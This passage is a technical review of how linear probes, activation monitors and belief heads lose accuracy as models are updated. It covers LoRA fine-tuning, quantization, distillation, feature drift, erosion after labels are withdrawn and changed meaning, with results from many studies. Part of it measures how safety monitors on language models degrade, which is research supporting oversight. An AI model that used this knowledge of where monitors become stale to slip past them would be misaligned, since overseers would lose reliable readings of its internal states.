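| Seemingly deleted | The concept is no longer active |
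| Recovered | A seemingly deleted concept becomes active again after a linear translation of the hidden states |
| Decodable | Translation fails, but a fresh classifier can predict the concept with an F1 score above 0 |
| Lost | Translation fails and the classifier's F1 score is 0 |

The translation is a linear map from new hidden states to old ones for the same images. Its weights W and offset b minimise the average of ‖W·h_new + b − h_old‖², and fitting them requires no class labels. A recovered concept is a clear case of misalignment, because a single linear map restores the format that the old readout was fitted to. Decodable concepts range from misaligned to badly eroded, depending on how well the fresh classifier performs.

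Filus and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with three methods that protect old tasks. The share of seemingly deleted concepts was highest for plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation. The share was lower for Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and for DER++, which combines such training with replay. In most set-ups, the translation reactivated a large fraction of the missing concepts. With LwF on the harder of two image collections, it left almost none missing. It also restored most of the accuracy that old probes for the first task's classes had lost, but recovery was complete only with LwF. Over ten tasks, the translation gradually recovered less under plain fine-tuning and DER++, which suggests a growing nonlinear change or erosion.

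After training on a second task, a classifier using DER++ was still 85.6 percent accurate on the first, down from 93.4. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy fell from 72.3 to 46.1 percent. Yet newly trained classifiers could predict the seemingly deleted concepts better under elastic weight consolidation than under DER++. A network's accuracy on an old task is therefore a poor guide to how well finer-grained concepts can be read from it, and the same may be true of a policy's continued reward.

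No concept met the definition of lost. That result is weaker than it sounds, because F1 is zero only if the classifier identifies no positive cases correctly. A nearly useless classifier is therefore enough to make a concept "decodable". Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score may indicate only marginal recoverability.

### Frozen monitors on updated language models

Developers of language models use frozen probes as *activation monitors*, which use the model's internal activity to flag conditions such as a harmful request. The model often changes after they fit the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how ordinary updates affect these monitors.

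Duan tested four monitors on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One monitor detects harmful prompts, and another detects personal information, such as a phone number, in otherwise similar text. A third, the refusal-compliance monitor, uses the XSTest prompt set to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. The last separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic text. Each monitor is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, using different subsamples of the training data, and then froze them.

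Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Duan trained three LoRA adapters per model, for general instructions, safe refusals and the removal of personal information, and tested each one as a separate add-on and again after merging it into the model's weights. The twelfth update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantized model. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma.

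Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization (8-bit and 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
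| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Overall, quantization caused big drops in 1.9 percent of cells. Duan suggests that it does little harm because engineers design it to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the hidden states too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The two LoRA rows are almost identical, which shows that the change in the weights matters, not how they are served. The table doesn't isolate the effect of QLoRA's quantized base, because QLoRA, which looks worst, had only a safety adapter, while each LoRA row averages over three purposes.

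The number of cells overstates how much independent evidence there is. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight training runs (three LoRA adapters and one QLoRA adapter for each model), and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

The monitors differed just as much. Across all updates, the privacy monitor had a big drop in 57 percent of its cells, the harmfulness monitor in 36 percent, the high-stakes monitor in 21 percent and the refusal-compliance monitor in 8 percent. These rates include the quantized cells, which had only 16 big drops in total. Among the fine-tuned cells alone, the privacy monitor therefore had a big drop in at least 344 of 420, or 82 percent, and the refusal-compliance monitor in at most 12 percent.

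To test for misalignment, Duan retrained probes on the updated models' hidden states. The median recovery was 0.98, so a retrained probe typically regained almost all of the lost AUC. This is the most direct evidence of misalignment in language models, but it comes from only 42 cells, and the information could still have eroded in a minority of them. A separate repair experiment on 216 cells also supports misalignment, because a linear map fitted without labels let the frozen probes recover.

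AUC can understate how much performance a monitor loses in use. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms might set the threshold so that the monitor flags only 1 percent of harmless cases. At that setting, the high-stakes monitor's detection rate fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points, although its median AUC fell by only 0.014.

### Readers at chance after 1,500 steps

Duan compared a model before and after a complete update. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, another single-author preprint, Dingeto (2026) followed probes during continued training. Dingeto trained small transformers, with eight layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, from scratch on 120,000 synthetic stories. Each story fills slots in a template, such as a name, a place and an object, so the correct label for every hidden state is known exactly.

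In all three random seeds, probes that had matched the model fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The hidden states still contained the facts, since a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to about 7,000 pairs of old and new hidden states, restored the probes' original performance. Such a map also worked between models that had started from different random weights.

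Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and a map that also stretched or mixed 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. Drift in a real network can therefore be more complicated than in the two-number example, where one angle describes the whole change in the hidden state.

The speed of this failure doesn't carry over directly to a large deployed model. In the same small-scale setting, Dingeto trained models with auxiliary heads for 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps is a substantial amount of further learning. A small network early in training probably also changes its hidden states more readily than a model that has finished a long pretraining. The result still shows that complete misalignment can happen during ordinary training, even when no one is trying to evade the probe.

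### Directions that rotate while probes keep working

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), also a single-author preprint, found almost no loss after much larger updates than Duan's adapters. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a *distilled* reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model.

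For each model, Tsatsos computed a safety direction, which points from the average hidden state for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35° and chat training by 17° to 34°. The frozen probes' AUCs on XSTest started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second prompt set not used in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUC.

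Tsatsos also calculated how much a rotation should lower the AUC in a simple case. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes form bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their centres are d′ standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are round clouds in the hidden state and the safety direction turns away from the probe by an angle θ, the distance between the centres shrinks to d′·cos θ while the standard deviation stays the same. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. A 35° rotation reduces d′ to 1.48 and the AUC to about 0.85.

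In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation that a fresh probe finds, more than the 82 to 86 percent the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on only four models.

A readout can become misaligned even if its AUC doesn't fall. On XSTest, a probe fitted to each of the eight successors scored higher than the base probe had on the base model, so the two classes were easier to separate in the successors. On OR-Bench, one frozen probe improved from 0.70 to 0.76 when Tsatsos moved it to the chat version of a 14-billion-parameter model, but a probe fitted to the chat version reached 0.82. The frozen probe improved despite being misaligned because the better information raised its score by more than the misalignment lowered it.

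AUC also doesn't detect shifts that affect all scores equally. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled models. A new threshold can recalibrate a monitor, but a belief head has to output correct probabilities. If drift adds 1 to the sum w·h + k in the robot's belief head, the AUC stays the same, but the head outputs 0.89 instead of the correct 0.75 for a door that clicked.

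### Why some readouts survive

Among larger updates, which directions change matters more than how much they change. Duan's adapters harmed the probes more than distillation did, even though the adapters train few weights and distillation is a far heavier intervention, so the size of the update alone cannot explain the difference between these results. Tiny changes are safe. In several models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone, Tsatsos found that the hidden states had barely moved (the average cosine similarity with the base model was at least 0.9998) and that the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002.

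Part of the contrast comes from the readout's starting AUC. By the cosine formula, a probe that starts at 0.90 loses slightly less than 0.05 after a 35° rotation, just under Duan's threshold for a big drop. All the rotations that Tsatsos measured could therefore have counted as minor under Duan's criterion, even if ignored directions did nothing to reduce the loss. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor started at 0.993 and can turn by about 50° before it loses 0.05, while the privacy monitor started at 0.848 and can turn by only about 36°.

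The same formula allows a fairer comparison of Duan's four monitors, because an AUC close to 1 barely changes when the classes get somewhat closer. When the median AUCs are converted to separations, the privacy monitor lost nearly a third of its separation, while the other three lost 8 to 12 percent. This calculation is rough because it assumes bell-shaped scores and uses medians over all twelve updates. But it suggests that the differences among the other three monitors come mostly from their starting margins, and that the privacy monitor is fragile for some additional reason.

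Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy monitor degraded. First, the presence of a phone number in otherwise similar text is a narrow fact, and the model may encode it in directions along which the hidden states vary little, so fine-tuning can displace it more easily than a broad theme like harmfulness. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle personal information differently. Retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor, though, because the refusal-compliance monitor stayed comparatively stable under safety training. Whether a particular door is locked is also a narrow fact, so a belief head may have more in common with the privacy monitor than with a detector of harmful requests, but nobody has tested this.

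Redundancy could also protect a readout. Suppose the robot's hidden state encodes the lock in three numbers, each +1 or −1, and the head adds them up. If further learning overwrites one of them with the state of the corridor lights, the other two still add up to +2 or −2, so the sign of the total stays right. A head that uses only the overwritten number drops to chance. Linear probes on a broad theme can use many copies of the information, while a narrow fact might have only one.

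Differences in method may also matter. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. Duan read only the final token of a chat-format prompt, from which the model starts its reply, and fine-tuning changes the replies. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because even the worst layer in Tsatsos's models lost only 0.03 with a simpler readout.

Duan and Tsatsos both find small changes on XSTest, the prompt set they share. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear staleness on the same prompts after small updates that trained models to refuse, and no comparable drop after quantization alone. The choice of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a stable probe either. None of these studies varied update size, margin and redundancy separately.

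### Features that stay put but respond to different things

So far, misalignment has meant that the direction encoding a fact moves. A network can also keep its directions and change which ones it uses. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The autoencoders' features, which are fixed directions in the hidden state, reconstructed the chat models' hidden states only 7 to 9 percent worse. When the base and chat models processed identical tokens, their hidden states clearly differed on about 13 to 17 percent of them. On those tokens, only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both. Each autoencoder activates 100 features at a time, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

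Refusal of harmful requests is a more concrete example. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B that responded most strongly to harmful compared with harmless instructions. Only five features appeared in both sets. They combined each set into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model's hidden states. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 0.7. The newly recruited features therefore help produce the refusals.

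The same change in a robot could make a frozen head fail even if no feature's direction moved. Suppose a locked door used to activate feature A, which has a large weight in the head, but after further learning it activates feature B, which has zero weight. The lock would no longer affect the head's output, although a newly trained probe would still detect it by putting weight on B. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't validate a readout, because the autoencoder can still describe the hidden state accurately when the fact has moved to features the head ignores.

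### Tests during reinforcement learning

None of these studies tests a belief head in a reinforcement-learning agent. The closest evidence from continued reward training is *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), in which a language model learned from a coding reward through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The score of a probe from the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. By the formula for the share of misalignment, refitting recovers 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or 52 percent. According to the paper, the gap doesn't cleanly divide the loss into rotation and lost information. The result is still a reason not to treat Duan's near-complete recovery as the rule, or to conclude from Tsatsos's nearly unchanged models that reinforcement learning leaves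 probes intact.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft and regains control after an interruption. Probes read facts such as the distance to other aircraft from the agent's LSTM state. A probe fitted to uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the memory has lost the fact or because it encodes the fact differently. The study also fits a probe to the interrupted flights to tell these cases apart. This tests for misalignment, but only between flights with and without an interruption. The missing experiment for stale belief heads would compare earlier and later weights.

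*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows an agent through training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted new probes for the agent's plans and tested them on data from that checkpoint. This shows how readable the plans were at each stage, but not whether an earlier probe would still have worked. Applying each old probe to the later checkpoints would test that.

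## Erosion: the information fades after supervision stops

If a fresh probe reads the lock less accurately than the head did when the labels stopped, the lost accuracy is *erosion*, and adjusting the old head's weights will not restore it.

It also helps to know how much of the fact the trunk would have encoded without any labels. Let A_control be the score of a fresh probe on a trunk that learned the same task but never had a belief head. With A₀ and A_fresh defined as before, the share of the labels' benefit that survives is

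(A_fresh − A_control) / (A₀ − A_control).

If the lock's AUC was 0.95 when the labels stopped, and the control trunk gives 0.75, the benefit was 0.20. If a fresh probe now reaches 0.80, the remaining benefit is 0.05, a quarter of the original.

### Heads that keep chosen words readable

Dingeto ran the closest thing to a label-withdrawal experiment, using small transformers whose frozen probes became unreliable within 1,500 steps as the models kept training. Dingeto's training method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains linear heads together with a language model on the loss L = L_LM + w·L_heads. L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, and w weights the heads' loss, as λ does for a belief head.

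Dingeto applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, during 500 million tokens of further training. The heads read the hidden state at layer 6 and learned to predict which of 64 common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which one stood eight tokens back. The text supplies all these labels.

A head can reach a low loss on rare words by always predicting that they are absent. With 512 words and no correction for rarity, the heads did this, and a fresh probe showed that nothing had become more readable. Dingeto therefore gave more weight to the cases where a word was present. A belief head for a rare event, such as a jammed lock, can fail in the same way, so a low belief loss does not prove that the trunk encodes the fact.

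With the corrected loss, 64 words and w = 0.1, fresh probes reached AUCs of 0.983 and 0.992 on two groups of supervised words, compared with 0.768 and 0.796 in a control model that had read the same text without heads. The extra readability came with an increase in next-token loss of about 0.010 nats, with a 95 percent interval from −0.015 to +0.034, so there may have been no real increase.

### What happened without the heads

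Dingeto then dropped the heads and fine-tuned both models on next-token prediction alone for 2,000 steps (131 million tokens). At each snapshot, Dingeto trained new probes on one set of labelled text and tested them on another. Because the probes were new each time, misalignment between an old probe and the updated model could not lower the scores.

In the table, the columns for words give the mean AUC, and the column for the word eight tokens back gives the accuracy of a 64-way choice. The control model's scores are in parentheses.

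| Steps without heads | Supervised words, group 1 | Supervised words, group 2 | Word eight tokens back | Words that never had heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 (0.768) | 0.992 (0.796) | 99.1% (11.5%) | 0.808 |
| 250 | 0.827 (0.769) | 0.849 (0.795) | 32.0% (15.1%) | 0.805 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 (0.771) | 0.823 (0.795) | 18.0% (11.8%) | 0.810 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 (0.770) | 0.812 (0.793) | 16.9% (13.6%) | 0.802 |

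After 250 steps, a little over a quarter of the heads' benefit remained for the two groups of words, and after 2,000 steps about a tenth remained. For the word eight tokens back, the share was 19 percent after 250 steps and 4 percent after 2,000. The model had learned these facts much more slowly than it lost them. During the original training with w = 0.1, the loss for identifying the word eight tokens back was still near chance after 400 steps.

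The drop in readability is unlikely to come from fine-tuning on a different text collection. Dingeto got almost the same result after 2,000 steps on unseen text from the original collection (0.790, 0.811 and 15.1 percent). General damage to the hidden states is also an unlikely cause, because the control model and the words that never had heads stayed level throughout. When Dingeto applied the head loss at every tenth step, most of the readability remained.

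The evidence is still thin, with one seed for each run and only linear probes. The learning rate may partly explain how fast the information faded. It had fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end of the original training, and fine-tuning returned it to the peak. The control model went through the same change, but it had no extra readability to lose.

The supervised facts are also words that the model has already read, so they involve no uncertainty. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so the hidden state at one position doesn't need its own copy of them. A recurrent agent stores past observations only in h, and if h loses the click of a lock, the agent can't look back for it. An agent whose reward depends on the click therefore needs to keep it in h more than Pythia needed to keep a copy of a recent word.

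*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) adds linear heads to world action models, which combine predicting future images with choosing actions. Like BCMAAC, it discards the heads after training, so they are absent during evaluation and deployment. Dingeto's result gives a reason to probe the model again if someone later fine-tunes it on new tasks.

### Surplus readability

Dingeto's numbers suggest a general argument. Belief supervision makes some facts more readable than the task alone would. Once the labels stop, no term in the loss rewards this extra readability, so further learning can wear it away until the trunk is about as readable as one that never had labels. Facts should remain readable to the extent that the task itself makes them so.

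The table fits this argument well. Readability fell towards the control's level but not below it, and the words that had no surplus did not become less readable. Dingeto also found that the model hardly used the supervised content, since overwriting it in the hidden state barely changed the model's behaviour.

In the synthetic stories, the task determines which facts are readable without heads. Each story mentions a name, a place and an object before the point where the probe reads the hidden state, but only the name comes up again afterwards. Without heads, the name was fully readable and the other two facts only partly. With heads, all three were fully readable. Under the surplus argument, withdrawing the heads should erode the place and the object but not the name. Dingeto ran the withdrawal only on Pythia, so this prediction is untested.

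However, the argument doesn't explain what would change the weights and so remove the surplus, which won't disappear merely because no loss protects it.

The task gradient is one such force. In a trunk that has settled under both losses with w = 0.1, it at first raises the heads' loss by ten units for every unit it lowers the next-token loss. Readability can therefore fall a lot while the language model gains almost nothing, which fits the tiny loss of performance that Dingeto measured. The Adam optimiser also rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient that always points the same way can move the weights about as fast as a large one.

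### How other outputs push a fact out

Training on a task can weaken the representation of a fact the task doesn't need, because facts share space in the hidden state. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, isolated this effect in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present a tenth of the time, and the hidden state has only four numbers. One feature, B, is independent of the others.

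The researchers first trained the output for B to stay near zero with the encoder fixed, so B remained in the hidden state. A linear probe detected it with an AUC of 0.867. They then let the encoder learn and trained only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps. The length of B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, and the AUC of a fresh linear probe fell to 0.508. In a matched run where B never appeared in the training inputs, the length stayed at 0.2, and a probe still reached an AUC of 0.702. B therefore faded largely because it disturbed the reconstruction of the other features.

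A short formula describes the pressure. Let v be the vector that a unit of B adds to the hidden state, σ² the variance of B, and n the number of outputs in the average. The matrix H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction of the hidden state. If those outputs otherwise stay fixed, their loss is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv.

Any part of v that affects the other outputs adds to their error without providing useful information. Under gradient flow, a component of v along a direction where H has strength k shrinks as exp(−2σ²kt/n), so a component with k = 0 doesn't change. For example, if the robot's code for the lock slightly affects its steering, training on steering shrinks the code. If the code lies in a direction that already has no effect on steering, this training doesn't shrink it, and the fact can stay readable even if it isn't useful for the task.

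A real policy could also remove the leak by changing its steering weights, which the formula holds fixed. The derivation also assumes that B is independent of the other features, but facts about a building are rarely independent. The theorem shows how erosion can happen, but not how common it is in large networks.

B had not vanished completely either. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still detected it with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the encoder learned. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to a tenth of the hidden state's original typical size, the probe's AUC fell to 0.506, roughly chance. Like the lock signal in the two-number example, B's signal had shrunk until a little noise could hide it.

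Some label-free losses erode a fact more directly. To make a model's hidden states easier to describe, Dingeto trained the model to bring them closer to reconstructions that a second network produced from text descriptions. But a description leaves out some information, and the training removed that information from the hidden states too. Newly trained probes were less accurate at every strength of this loss, although the model predicted text as well as before.

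### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in representation

Random movement of the weights can also wear a fact away, usually more slowly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar can expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols, and four levels of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. After training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol.

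The share of deleted expansions in the models' output quickly fell from half to nearly zero. But when a sequence contained a deleted expansion, the model's hidden state was still almost the same as with an allowed expansion of the same symbol, and the model still predicted the next token almost as well as possible. The similarity and the prediction accuracy declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

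The researchers varied the learning rate η to find the cause of each change. Adam moves each weight by roughly η at every step. In t steps, a weight travels about η·t if the steps all point the same way, but only about η·√t if they point in random directions. Covering a fixed distance d therefore takes about d/η steps under a steady push and (d/η)² steps under noise. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 should make changes caused by a steady push about three times slower and changes caused by noise about eleven times slower. The loss of deleted expansions from the output slowed as expected for a steady push, and the decline of the hidden states slowed as expected for noise.

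In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The output stopped changing, but the hidden states declined on the same schedule. This supports the view that noise in the updates caused the slow decline. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the decline, while weight decay could make it happen sooner.

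The falling score of their linear probe is weaker evidence of erosion than it may seem, because the researchers fitted the probe only to sequences with allowed expansions and then tested it on deleted ones. The model may have begun to encode the deleted expansions in another format, which a probe fitted to them might still read. But the models also got worse at using deleted expansions for prediction at the same time, so the change affected more than the probe's score. In a further run with one seed, models retrained before the slow decline recovered the rules of the three higher levels much faster than a new model learned them. Models retrained after the decline had this advantage only for the rules at the top level.

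These scaling rules help narrow down what happened to Pythia. Weight decay acts over roughly 1/(η·λ_wd) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ_wd is the decay strength. Dingeto's training settings were η = 0.0001 and λ_wd = 0.01, which gives a million steps. If the fine-tuning used the same weight decay, the decay was far too slow to explain the loss after 250 steps.

The remaining explanations are a steady push and random noise. The speed of the loss suggests a push, because noise took a very long time to do damage in the artificial grammar. But Luo and colleagues also trained a model on mixed English and French text and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its hidden states began to lose the difference between coherent and scrambled French soon after step 100. Speed alone therefore can't identify the cause, but running the Pythia experiment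 at several learning rates could. If a learning rate ten times lower makes the loss of readability ten times slower, a push is responsible. If the loss becomes a hundred times slower, noise is responsible.

An agent's representations change later than its behaviour, so a belief can stay readable for some time after the policy stops using it. Suppose the building's managers move the robot's charger so that the robot no longer needs to go back through a door. Its route changes within days. A newly trained probe for the lock may still work well then, but that doesn't guarantee it will work a month later.

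### A belief the agent needs and one it doesn't

Suppose the robot had labels for whether each of two doors was locked. Its charger is behind door A, and nothing behind door B affects its reward. When the labels stop, probes read both locks equally well. The surplus argument predicts that fresh probes for door A will keep most of that accuracy, because a robot that loses track of that lock sometimes runs out of power. For door B, the accuracy of fresh probes should fall towards the level found in a robot that never had labels.

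Research on agents that never had belief labels supports the direction of this prediction. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) studies recurrent networks that learn a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward from each action. It measures the mutual information between a network's hidden states and the correct beliefs. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it includes information that a linear probe would miss. As the networks learned, it rose for beliefs about variables that matter to the best actions and fell for beliefs about variables that don't.

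The networks that Lambrechts studied had no surplus information from labels, so the result shows that learning from reward can remove information the agent doesn't need, but not how long a surplus would last. Allchin's automata give another reason to expect a difference between tasks, since agents trained on reward alone learned the hidden state far better in some automata than in others.

Some distinctions within a belief can also be more useful than others. Suppose the robot must decide at once whether to go back to door A, and goes only if the probability that it is locked is below one half. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 then lead to the same action, so reward gives the hidden state no reason to distinguish them. The difference matters if the robot can decide later, because the caretaker may unlock the door in the meantime. A probability of 0.75 falls below one half after four minutes,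 and one of 0.9 after six. If the policy only ever makes the immediate choice, the belief could erode into a yes or no. A fresh probe would still predict that yes or no, but an engineer who wanted calibrated probabilities would have lost much of the information that training on labels had added.

The surplus argument is therefore strongest for facts irrelevant to reward and for precision finer than the policy's decisions require. These may be the facts people most want a belief head to report, because they can infer the others from what the agent does.

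### When the task stops needing the fact

The task's own support for a fact can also change. An early example comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) measured what a discriminator encodes about an image's subject, such as a dog's breed, even though it never receives such labels. Every 100,000 steps, they fitted a new linear classifier to the discriminator's hidden states to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belonged to. Accuracy rose for the first 500,000 steps and then fell.

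Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of information to the discriminator's changing task. The discriminator needs only the features that separate real images from the generator's current output, and these change as the generator improves. Against a perfect generator, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image, which requires no knowledge of the image.

In one experiment, a GAN's discriminator had a second head that predicted whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program that turns the images sets the angle, so nobody has to label them. After a million training steps, new classifiers trained on the discriminator's last block of layers reached 38.3 percent accuracy with this loss and a change to the generator's normalisation, compared with 7.4 percent without them. A discriminator trained only on the rotation task reached 19.5 percent,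 so combining the rotation loss with the task of spotting fakes maintained more class information than rotation alone.

Unstable training makes this evidence harder to interpret. The plain GAN often broke down around the time its discriminator lost the class information, and its results varied widely between runs. Either the forgetting or the breakdown may have caused the other. The rotation loss prevented both, so the comparison doesn't show which came first.

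The discriminator never had class labels, so it must have learned the lost information from its task, and it lost that information when the task changed. The same can happen to a deployed agent if its own learning changes what it needs to know. A robot that finds a route around door A no longer needs to know whether the door is locked. As that information erodes, a fresh probe can score lower than one trained on the control trunk as it was when the labels stopped. An experiment on withdrawn labels therefore needs a control agent that keeps learning alongside the first one. Without it, a fall in readability could be due to either the loss of the labels or the discovery of a better route.

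## Changed meaning: confident answers about something else

When the robot finds a route around door A and its hidden state stops tracking the lock, the belief head still maps h to a number between 0 and 1, and that number can be close to either end. At 90° in the rotation example, the frozen head tracked the corridor lights with full margin. A readout has *changed meaning* when it still gives definite answers but they track something other than the agent's belief about the labelled fact. Rotation and fading can both cause this, and so can changes that leave the readout's accuracy high.

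### Three conditions for reading a belief

A readout of the robot's belief about a lock should meet three conditions:

- *Accuracy*: the output tracks whether the door is locked.
- *Fidelity*: the output tracks the robot's own estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.
- *Use*: the robot acts on the state that the readout reads, so changing that state would change what the robot does.

A test against labels measures only accuracy. Suppose an unlocked door clicks and the robot puts the probability that it is locked at 0.75. A head that outputs 0.1 scores better than one that outputs 0.75, but it misreports the robot's belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard beliefs have to meet, so a false belief is defective but still a belief. Because a competent agent is right most of the time, a readout of the fact and a readout of the belief usually give nearly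 the same answers.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians walking between 24 places. Every place is open, but in most episodes the pedestrian wrongly believes that three to five of them are closed. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and destination from their path. The simulator supplies the pedestrians' beliefs as labels.

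Every place in this world is open, so a readout that always answered "open" would be right about the world but would never find a false belief. It would still match about 86 percent of the pedestrians' beliefs, more than the 76.1 percent that the trained belief head matched. The head did find some false beliefs, with an F1 score of 33.3 percent. This score combines the share of its "closed" answers that match the pedestrian's belief with the share of believed-closed places it finds. Always answering "open" would score 0 and always answering "closed" about 24 percent, so the head did only modestly better than a trivial rule.

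Whether a model uses the information in its hidden state is a separate question. Editing the hidden state often changed what Allchin's agents did but barely changed what Dingeto's language model did.

Four cases show how the conditions can separate:

| Case | Accuracy | Fidelity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is mistaken and the head reports the truth | Yes | No | No |
| The head follows a correlate that no longer matches the fact | No | Only if the agent's estimate rests on the same correlate | Only if the agent acts on that correlate |
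| The agent has learned something new and the head follows | Yes, if what it learned is true | Yes | Yes |
| The policy reuses a belief layer as a private signal | Not reliably | No | Yes |

### A mistaken agent with a correct head

A head computes its answer from h, which can contain information the policy doesn't use. Suppose each lock has a small indicator light. Training on belief labels made the trunk encode the light, but the policy learned from reward to rely on the click. When an unlocked door clicks, the head correctly outputs a low probability, 0.05, that the door is locked, but the robot turns away as though it were locked. Anyone who used the head's output to predict the robot's route would be wrong.

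A language model can hold several estimates in one hidden state. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories in which a character may be mistaken, and fitted separate probes for the beliefs of the protagonist and of an all-knowing observer, the oracle. Linear probes could find both in the attention heads of two seven-billion-parameter models, but the hidden states were generally biased towards the oracle's beliefs. Training a probe only on the true state of the story would not teach it to pick out the protagonist's beliefs.

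The story's author can write down what the protagonist believes, so beliefs can be labeled separately from facts. A simulator records whether the robot's door is locked, but not what the robot thinks. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the lack of belief labels by counting a statement as one of the model's beliefs if its probe classifies the statement as true, whatever the correct label is. This definition allows for false beliefs, but it assumes that the probe reads beliefs.

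### A correlate that stops matching the fact

In most training data, the labelled fact is correlated with other properties. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that training a truth probe requires clear, settled statements, and that the true ones are usually also easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe could learn any of these properties and get the same score. The paper therefore asks for criteria beyond accuracy, such as coherence among the beliefs a probe attributes to a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that its own truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. The risk is greatest for plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed.

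Suppose that in the robot's simulator, door handles are red on locked doors and green on unlocked ones, except on one door in twenty. A head that uses handle colour is right 95 percent of the time in the simulator. In a new building where half the doors are locked and the colours are random, it is right 50 percent of the time.

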